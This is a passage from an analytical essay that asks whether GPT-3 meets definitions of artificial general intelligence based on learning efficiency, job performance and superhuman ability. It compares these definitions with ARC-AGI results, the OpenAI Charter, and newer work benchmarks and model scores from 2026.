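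In *GPT-3*, Floridi and Chiriatti consider three kinds of test: mathematical questions, the Turing test (which they treat as a test of meaning) and ethical questions. They conclude that GPT-3 is not designed to pass any of them, and dismiss as science fiction the idea that it is the beginning of general AI.

The argument that GPT-3 was not designed for such tests is weak, because OpenAI did not design it to do SAT analogies either, and it outscored the average college applicant on them. A model trained to predict text can acquire abilities that nobody planned. The idea that GPT-3 was a beginning is also a prediction about later models. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to Floridi and Chiriatti, points out that performance was still improving steadily as models grew, so much larger ones were likely to follow. Later models did far better on mathematics and many other tests, but their success does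 not make GPT-3 itself more general.

A more serious objection is that a wide range of text is not the same as a wide range of abilities. GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, show the difference even in everyday English. It scored 92% on a test that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, but 49.4%, no better than chance, on one that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Neither test requires specialist knowledge, so a list of the subjects GPT-3 could discuss would not have predicted the gap.

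MMLU cannot reveal this kind of unevenness because its questions differ only in subject. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that existing AGI benchmarks do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

A model can also describe an action without performing it. One user gave a GPT model the start of a report on a gene from a horse virus. The model continued the report by naming two real programs for analysing proteins and reporting their results, although it had run neither. This did not worry the user much, because the model had identified suitable tools and someone could connect it to them.

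OpenAI tried something similar with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to search the web and read pages. OpenAI found that WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat common misconceptions. It still did worse than people, partly because it sometimes quoted unreliable sources. The improvement over GPT-3 supports the idea that tools can fill some of a language model's gaps. However, WebGPT had extra training and a browser, so its results are not evidence that GPT-3 could do the same alone.

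Some critics reject the question because they think "general intelligence" is meaningless. If intelligence is the ability to use information to reach a goal in some environment, there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments, and no system can have all of them. On this view, GPT-3 is very good at continuing text, whereas people mostly use language to express their intentions and to understand those of others.

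This is a good argument against an intelligence that can solve every problem, but few of the definitions of AGI require one. Most compare a system with people, who also cannot do everything. Generality can then be a matter of degree, measured by how many different goals a system can reach and how well. GPT-3 could pursue many more goals than a chess program, but it reached many of them only sometimes.

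## Does GPT-3 meet definitions based on learning efficiency?

GPT-3 does badly on definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns. It could learn some simple tasks from examples in a prompt, but it didn't retain what it learned from them, and its knowledge came from hundreds of times more text than a keen reader reads in a lifetime. It scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test designed to measure learning efficiency.

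### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reduce ten informal definitions, most of them by psychologists, to one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything it can act in, such as a game or an exam.

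Knowledge alone is not enough under this definition. Legg and Hutter discuss a 1921 proposal that intelligence is the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge someone has, and ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They also point out that most IQ tests are *static*, meaning they test what people know and can solve at the time. Someone who learns quickly but had little schooling may do badly. A *dynamic* test would give feedback after each problem and check whether the test-taker improves. GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text, so its score on MMLU, a static test, could make it look like a better learner than it is.

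One of their examples of an environment is a game in which a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A correct guess wins a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so a player who notices the bias and starts guessing two will win twice as often. The player isn't told about the bias and can only discover it by playing.

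The full definition adds up an agent's success over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all *computable* ones, whose behaviour (or the probabilities behind it) a computer program can work out.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total cannot exceed 1.
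- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. One that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so simple environments make up most of the total.

Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct because the rule is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that reason in the same way. *A Decision Theoretic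 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their use of a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because the choice of weights could change which of two agents scores higher.

Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because being sure of K for an environment would require checking that no shorter program describes it. Some of those programs never finish running, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get closer and closer to the answer, but nobody can confirm that it has reached it. Some tests based on similar ideas are more practical, such as one by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, listed by AGI Society, that puts agents in automatically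 generated interactive environments.

GPT-3 therefore has no exact score. It could play the coin game if other software added each result to the prompt, and it might do fairly well in short, simple games. In longer games, the early rounds would eventually no longer fit in its context window, so it couldn't use them. Even an exact score would not settle whether GPT-3 is an AGI, because Legg and Hutter's scale has no pass mark.

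In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that no system with finite resources could be very good in all computable environments. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. This would be a good objection to a definition that set a pass mark, but it is weaker against one that rates systems on a scale. The theorem also concerns performance averaged evenly over all problems, whereas Legg and Hutter weight environments very unevenly.

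A more important limitation for GPT-3 is that learning speed affects universal intelligence only indirectly. A slow learner misses rewards, but an agent built with the right strategy collects them all without learning anything.

### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

Chollet's 2019 definition deals with this by dividing skill by what went into it. In simplified form, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)].

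*Prior knowledge* is what the system has before it starts on a task, and *experience* is the information it gets while learning the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test differs from that experience. A pupil who has practised 7 × 8 doesn't need to generalise to answer it again, but needs to generalise a little to answer 70 × 80. Chollet counts only information relevant to the task, so a million words about cookery add nothing to the denominator if the task is chess.

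Chollet focuses mainly on human-like intelligence, which he calls general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues consider limited generality a contradiction in terms, though their objection is mostly to the word "general". They do see an advantage in definitions based on learning, because a tester can measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, whereas a definition based on what a system can already do needs an ever-growing list of tests.

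Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment despite having insufficient knowledge and resources. The system must have limited computing power, respond in time, and cope with situations that nobody prepared it for. A calculator, however accurate, is not intelligent by this definition because it has everything it needs for its sums. Wang's definition depends on whether a system adapts under these limits, rather than on how much it gains from a given amount of information, as in Chollet's definition.

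### The same exam score from different amounts of reading

Suppose that GPT-3 and a person both score 43.9% on MMLU. The person is a keen reader who manages 250 words a minute for two hours a day over 60 years:

250 × 120 × 365 × 60 ≈ 660 million words.

GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 210 billion words, roughly 320 times as many as the person would have read. The person's reading habits are assumed, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Someone who read for eight hours a day would still have read only about an eightieth as many words as GPT-3 was trained on.

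If everything else in Chollet's formula were equal, the person would be about 320 times as intelligent as GPT-3 on this task, even though their scores are the same. Word counts are a crude measure of experience because much of what GPT-3 and the person read has nothing to do with the exam. However, GPT-3's training text probably included more of the exam's facts in nearly the same form as the questions, so GPT-3 had less generalising to do, which would widen the gap.

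Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness makes a similar objection to the models of 2026. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than people and should have "read far less than us", rather than needing to take in the whole internet. This standard is higher than human efficiency, which GPT-3 already falls far short of.

One reply is that human learning also draws on evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain, while GPT-3 started training with random weights. In Chollet's formula, whatever people inherit counts as prior knowledge, which increases the denominator and lowers their score.

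The reply is correct in principle, but it probably narrows the gap on an exam only slightly. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it can hold two bits, which limits the whole genome to about 750 megabytes. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 250 gigabytes of Common Crawl text that GPT-3 processed in training. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world, and little of that is directly relevant to tax law or organic chemistry. Evolution may instead have given people a very good way of learning. That would explain why they need so much less text, but it would not make GPT-3 an equally efficient learner.

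The comparison also leaves out what people see, hear and do. Counting that experience would increase the human figure in the denominator more for everyday physics than for law.

### What GPT-3 learned from its prompts

GPT-3 looks more efficient if we count only what it learned after training. Brown and colleagues found that, on average over 42 tests, larger models gained more from solved examples in the prompt.

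Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, in which a model reads a passage and has to supply the last word. GPT-3 got 76.2% right without examples. Part of the difficulty is that nothing in the passage indicates that it ends after one more word, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues then rewrote the test as fill-in-the-blank questions, such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____", where the answer is "Bob". With several such examples, GPT-3 scored 86.4%. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

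GPT-3 made good use of the examples, but it could already understand the passages. The examples mainly showed it that the answer was always a single word. With only one example, it scored 72.5%, worse than with none. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

Tests with invented words come closer to measuring real learning, because GPT-3's training text could not have contained their meanings. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a definition of each word and asked for a sentence using it. For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed" at each other for several minutes and then went out for ice cream. One definition is very little experience, but the generalisation was also easy, because GPT-3 could already use English verbs and the definition was in the prompt.

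Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or only recognises it. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues tested this by giving 12 models, including GPT-3, randomly labelled examples of tasks such as classifying short texts. Accuracy barely fell, though a model that learned the task from the labels should have done much worse. The examples seemed to help mostly by showing what the texts looked like, which labels were possible and how to format an answer.

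In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that "negative", for instance, stood for a favourable review. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings of the words, while the largest models tended to follow the examples. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because random labels contain no rule to learn and leave a model only its earlier training to rely on, whereas reversed labels contain a consistent rule that contradicts that training. Both studies support Brown and colleagues' guess that the answer varies by task, and the second suggests that it also varies by model.

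### ARC-AGI-1 and fixed weights

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to measure learning with as little help from recognition as possible. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule. A typical puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed area. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas that children have by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the private set of puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

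GPT-3 scored 0% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Its small context window of 2,048 tokens put it at a disadvantage. A puzzle with three solved pairs, a new grid and its answer has eight grids. At one token per cell, these fit only if they average 256 cells (16 by 16) or fewer, and some puzzles have grids of 30 by 30. The small window cannot explain the whole result, because GPT-3 also failed the puzzles that fitted.

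An ARC-AGI score depends partly on computing power, so it is not a pure measure of learning efficiency either. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a system could reach 85% by having a language model write and correct about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars. They conclude that a score means little unless the computing budget is also known.

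They attribute much of language models' failure to fixed weights. By the end of 2024, no system that predicted the answer grid directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%. The winning entry that year scored 53.5% by training its model further on each puzzle's examples before answering.

However, models can also adapt without changing their weights. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the best ARC-AGI-1 scores of OpenAI's general models rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. o3 then scored 87.5% with a very large computing budget. It reasoned at length before answering, which GPT-3 was not trained to do. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, the newest language models of March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without such reasoning. This suggests that more of the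 training that produced GPT-3 was not enough to do well on the test.

A model that solves one puzzle gets no better at the next unless it keeps what it learned. Many critics think an AGI must be able to keep adding skills in this way, which they call *continual learning*. GPT-3 can't do this because its weights are fixed. It therefore also fails Wang's definition, at least if adapting means more than responding to the current prompt.

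Continual learning is separate from learning efficiency. A system could remember everything and still need a million examples to learn anything, while a person with amnesia might learn a card game in five minutes and forget it by the next day. GPT-3 could learn some tasks from a few examples, but it could not retain what it learned from them.

A system can keep lasting memory outside its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays unfamiliar games and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. It can consult these files after its context window fills up, and its weights don't change in response to the test games. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its language model has 176 billion parameters before compression, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, so GPT-3's main limitation was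 probably not its size.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a dynamic test in Legg and Hutter's sense. It consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. They must work out what each action does and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

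In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it scores systems on how many actions they need compared with people. A player who tries everything at random will eventually win some levels but will get a low score.

People could solve all the games, while the leading models of March 2026 scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions despite its mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from the mistake. Both models also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Frogger, so their knowledge sometimes interfered with learning.

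Scores rose very quickly after that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the *harness*, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains as the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for newer models:

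| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

A model plays these games through a long series of requests. With the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the standard harness. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

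ARC Prize reports both kinds of score. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. But the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The model isn't given the rules with either harness, so it has to learn them.

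With the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from tests with around 500 members of the public. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra therefore learned these games more efficiently than people did.

But this measure counts only moves in the game, not Astra's reasoning between moves or all the text it trained on, so it does not answer Bach's objection. The designers try to make prior knowledge irrelevant by inventing new games and leaving out words, numbers and familiar symbols, but they cannot rule out that developers train models on large numbers of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 called the number 3 green, the colour it stands for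 in ARC-AGI puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colours.

### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was one. The games have a narrow format, rules that never involve chance, and definite goals, while real problems are often much less tidy. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects the model to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

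Very small systems also show that a puzzle score may indicate little about other abilities. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with just 7 million parameters, not trained on any general text, were competitive on ARC-AGI. In the 2026 competition, according to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters and no earlier training scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These specialised networks are far better than GPT-3 at grid puzzles but cannot translate a sentence or answer a trivia question. Chollet's definition would not rank them above GPT-3 for their puzzle-solving alone, because it averages over a range of tasks, of which grid puzzles are only one kind.

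## Does GPT-3 meet definitions based on human work or superhuman performance?

Some people define AGI by whether a machine can do human jobs, an ability that exams and grid puzzles don't test directly. GPT-3 does not meet these definitions. It could write short texts that people were willing to pay for, but could not do a whole job, even one that consists of reading and writing. It is even further from meeting definitions that require a machine to outperform people.

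### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). He would measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. His 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, give 22 examples from an American list of more than 1,500 jobs, including paralegal, proofreader, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor.

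Nilsson asked only for acceptable work, so a machine would not have to beat the people who do these jobs now. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay *What is AGI?* (2013), he also made the test easier by requiring only that machines be able to automate a job, whether or not any employer uses them for it. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy whip manufacturing did.

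Read literally, the test does not require generality, because a collection of 1,500 programs, each built for one job, would pass. MIRI imagines a similar collection of narrow programs and argues that it would not be a general intelligence, because it might be unable to apply what it learned in one field to another. Nilsson also wanted to avoid such a collection, and argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

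GPT-3 can't do at least nine of his 22 examples because they are mainly physical. Its best chance is probably proofreading, which involves only text. But GPT-3's context window has to hold both the original and the corrected copy, so it could take only about 700 words at a time. Even if software fed it a book in pieces, it could not detect that a character's name is spelled differently in chapters one and nine, because no piece would contain both spellings.

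A few examples in the prompt were often enough to set GPT-3 a new task, but an employer would have to repeat them for every piece of work, using up part of its context window. A defender of GPT-3 could reply that Nilsson's test is about what a system can be taught, and that developers could train GPT-3 further for each job, as OpenAI did for web searching with WebGPT. Further training can add skills, but it does not by itself enlarge that window.

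### The OpenAI Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI's Charter has the best-known definition of AGI in terms of work: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the Charter that April, when it was new. OpenAI released GPT-3 two years later, so we can judge it by a standard its developer had already set.

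OpenAI does not specify how autonomous "highly autonomous" is. A reasonable minimum is that someone can give the system a goal and leave it to work. GPT-3 produced text when a program sent it a prompt, and then stopped. It could not open a file, send an email or find out whether its advice had worked. Programmers could have written software to turn its text into actions and send back the results, but a record of those actions would soon have filled its context window.

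Some who use the Charter's wording drop this clause. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define AGI mainly by measurable performance and set autonomy aside. Todd gives a reason to keep it in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026. He argues that AI with narrower abilities than people is a tool that makes them more productive, whereas a system that can act independently and do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce.

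The Charter also requires AGI to *outperform* people. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, compared its definition with three others and found that those require only performance comparable to that of humans. Sarma and colleagues also use a weaker requirement, "at or above human level."

Which humans the system has to outperform matters even more. GPT-3 scored higher than untrained crowdworkers on MMLU, but below expert level in all 57 subjects. Todd thinks that randomly selected people are the wrong comparison, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. A reader of his essay replied that human ability varies enormously with the time and tools people have. Someone with a pencil is much better at arithmetic than someone without one. This objection does not help the case for GPT-3 much, because it would have to replace people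 who have ordinary office tools.

Todd also suggests testing the whole definition by asking whether you would prefer to hire an AI over a person for almost any job. This test considers price and speed as well as quality. GPT-3 wrote much faster than any human, so employers might have preferred it for some small tasks where mistakes mattered little, but few would have preferred it for a whole job.

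*Most* could refer to jobs, hours or money, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that six in ten workers do physical jobs for $30,000 a year and the other four do desk jobs for $60,000. Physical work then makes up 60% of jobs but only 43% of pay:

(6 × 30,000) / (6 × 30,000 + 4 × 60,000) = 0.43.

A system without a body could outperform people at most work if work is measured by pay, but not at most jobs. Baum and Villasenor looked at the ten most common American jobs on the recruitment site Indeed in March 2023. The list started with cashier, food preparation worker and stocking associate, and bookkeeper was the only clear desk job. GPT-3 fails on both measures because it could not do most desk jobs either.

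The last part, *economically valuable*, leaves out unpaid work such as looking after one's own children, which takes a lot of general ability. It also makes the target unstable, because work tends to fall in price when machines do it cheaply, and so may lose much of its economic value. If "valuable" meant valuable at the time of judging, the work that counted would increasingly be whatever machines could not do. A fixed list of jobs from a particular year would avoid this.

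People who build tests of AI at work also disagree about which work to count. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from the US government's classification of occupations and removes those whose core work is not digital. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose work by its share of the economy or from a list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so they test models on work such as chip design, finance and law, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. Their selection makes sense for predicting revenue but poorly matches a definition that covers "most" work.

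Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Charter definition as impossible to assess, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. This seems too strong, since testers could estimate performance from a representative sample of jobs, as pollsters estimate opinion without asking everyone. Agreeing on what the sample should represent is harder, but GPT-3 would fail on any reasonable sample.

OpenAI now puts less emphasis on AGI. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that deal increasingly with the present as well as with a future AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

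### News articles and early commercial uses

GPT-3's best result on a task resembling paid work was in writing news. Brown and colleagues took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a prompt containing three earlier articles as examples, followed by the new title and subtitle, and GPT-3 wrote an article of about 200 words. Around 80 Americans read a mixture of human and GPT-3 articles and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one.

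Readers were right 52% of the time, excluding "I don't know" answers. The 95% confidence interval was 49% to 54%, so they may have been doing no better than guessing. Readers were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, so most were evidently making an effort. In a second experiment with articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52%.

The GPT-3 article that readers found hardest to identify as machine-written was about a split in the United Methodist Church. Only 12% of their judgements about it were correct. The article reports that about a tenth of the denomination left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, the Evangelical United Brethren merged with the Methodists that year to form the United Methodist Church, so an editor who printed the article would have had to publish a correction.

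GPT-3 was bound to make such mistakes because it had only a headline to work from. Before writing, a reporter has to find out what happened by phoning people or reading documents, and GPT-3 could do neither. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 could imitate the style of a short news article, which is one part of a journalist's job.

Businesses still found uses for GPT-3. OpenAI started to sell access to it and its smaller versions in June 2020. In March 2021, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using the models, and that the models were producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. That is as many as 4.5 million people would produce by writing 1,000 words a day each. One company used GPT-3 to summarise what customers had written in surveys and support chats, and the game AI Dungeon used it to continue players' stories.

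These uses had some economic value, so GPT-3 partly satisfies that clause of the Charter. But the people who built and used the applications decided what to ask for and what to do with the answers. They also chose tasks that suited it, such as telling stories in a fantasy game, where, unlike in a tax return, strange output may even improve the result.

### Exams and whole work tasks

MIRI suggests making Nilsson's test precise by giving machines a vocational exam for every important job. American lorry drivers, for example, need to pass both a written exam and a driving exam. GPT-3 could have attempted the written exam, but a person who passed only that would not be allowed to drive a lorry. Nearly all the exam results that people cite for language models are for the written part of a profession's exams.

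An exam question comes with the information the test-taker needs and has a definite answer. At work, people often have to find out what the problem is, get the information from several places, and notice when something has gone wrong. They also have to get many steps right in a row. If a system has a 95% chance of getting each step right and never corrects a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task correctly only

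0.95²⁰ = 36%

of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Four percentage points would look like a small improvement on an exam, but here they more than double the success rate.

Newer tests measure whole tasks. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) uses office workflows based on those of customers of Zapier, a company that connects business software. One task might involve customer records, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The model has to find out how to operate each application, follow the company's written policies, and ignore irrelevant or misleading records. It is scored only on the final state of the applications, so a good explanation earns no credit. The public version has 600 workflows across 47 simulated applications, according to *ShellBench* (2026).

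Agents' Last Exam has 1,490 longer tasks in 55 fields. Sun and colleagues worked with more than 250 experts, who submitted projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. In one task, the system has to move a running cheetah from one video into another by tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Sun and colleagues want a pass to show that a system is able to do sustained professional work, "not merely to answer questions about it".

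In September 2026 OpenAI published the following results for these two tests and for GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 31.4% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 18.1% | 53.6% |
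| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 17.4% | 48.7% |

All five models score within four points of each other on the exam, but the best completes more than twice as many office workflows as the worst. GPT-5.6 Sol has the second-highest exam score and the second-lowest score on AutomationBench. The exam results are therefore a poor guide to which model to use for office work.

Scores on work tasks are also rising quickly. In April, the best models scored below 10% on AutomationBench. In June, Sun and colleagues reported that the average system fully completed less than 1% of the hardest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and the best system less than 10%. OpenAI's 59.3% may cover a different mix of tasks, so it is not directly comparable.

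Some of the clearest evidence on paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An AI succeeds on a project if human judges rate its work at least as good as that of the professional who did the job. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

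In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and did not match the picture. A judge had to open the model in the right software to notice. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried in place of people overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. GPT-3's news articles similarly looked like finished work until someone checked them.

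Models released since then still fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability. On GDPx, the best model scored 12% in early November 2026.

GPT-3 could not attempt most of these tests, because they require operating software. If models that answer well over 90% of difficult science questions still fail at much professional work, GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU is no reason to think it could do a professional's job.

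### From human level to superhuman

The Charter's word "outperform" already sets the standard above human level. In everyday use, the meaning of "AGI" has moved further. Baum and Villasenor introduced AGI to readers in 2023 as "a superintelligent AI recognizable from science fiction", although most of the definitions they listed require only human-level ability. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in September 2026 that many people now say AGI when they mean *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability, and that others use the term to ask whether a machine has a soul or is conscious.

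His complaint is fair, because someone who uses "AGI" to mean superintelligence has no separate word for generality. GPT-3 and a pocket calculator both fail a superhuman standard, so that standard doesn't capture the breadth that made GPT-3 new.

Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." He and other early AGI researchers expected machines to pass it, since they saw no reason why people should be the most intelligent things possible.

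Todd accepts that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but he gives an economic argument for choosing the human level. If AI can do almost everything people can, it can replace them instead of only helping them, and it can do the research that produces better AI. Either could change the economy much faster than earlier technologies did. This is a good reason to watch for that level, though it depends on AI's effects and not on any natural boundary in intelligence.

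The unevenness of AI abilities may also explain some of the drift. Todd describes the models of early 2026 as superhuman at reading and recalling information but worse than almost everyone at some other things, such as managing a project over several days. By the time such a system's weakest abilities match a person's, its strongest will be far beyond any person's, so the first machine to reach the human level in everything would probably be superhuman at most things. GPT-3 was also uneven, but its weak areas were far below the human level and very few of its strengths were above it.

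### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would replace the term AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

Their main argument is that human intelligence is not general. People are good at what their ancestors needed to survive, and don't notice how much they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he is weak compared with modern chess programs. Some animals navigate by echo, which people cannot do well. On this view, a machine that matched people in everything would still be specialised and unable to do many useful tasks.

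Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can represent only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Suppose a rule takes ten yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer. The facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the rule needs an answer for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. No brain or computer could store more than a minute share of them, so no finite system can have universal ability. However, nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody has a reason to learn, and one can still call people general because they can learn a wide range of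 useful things.

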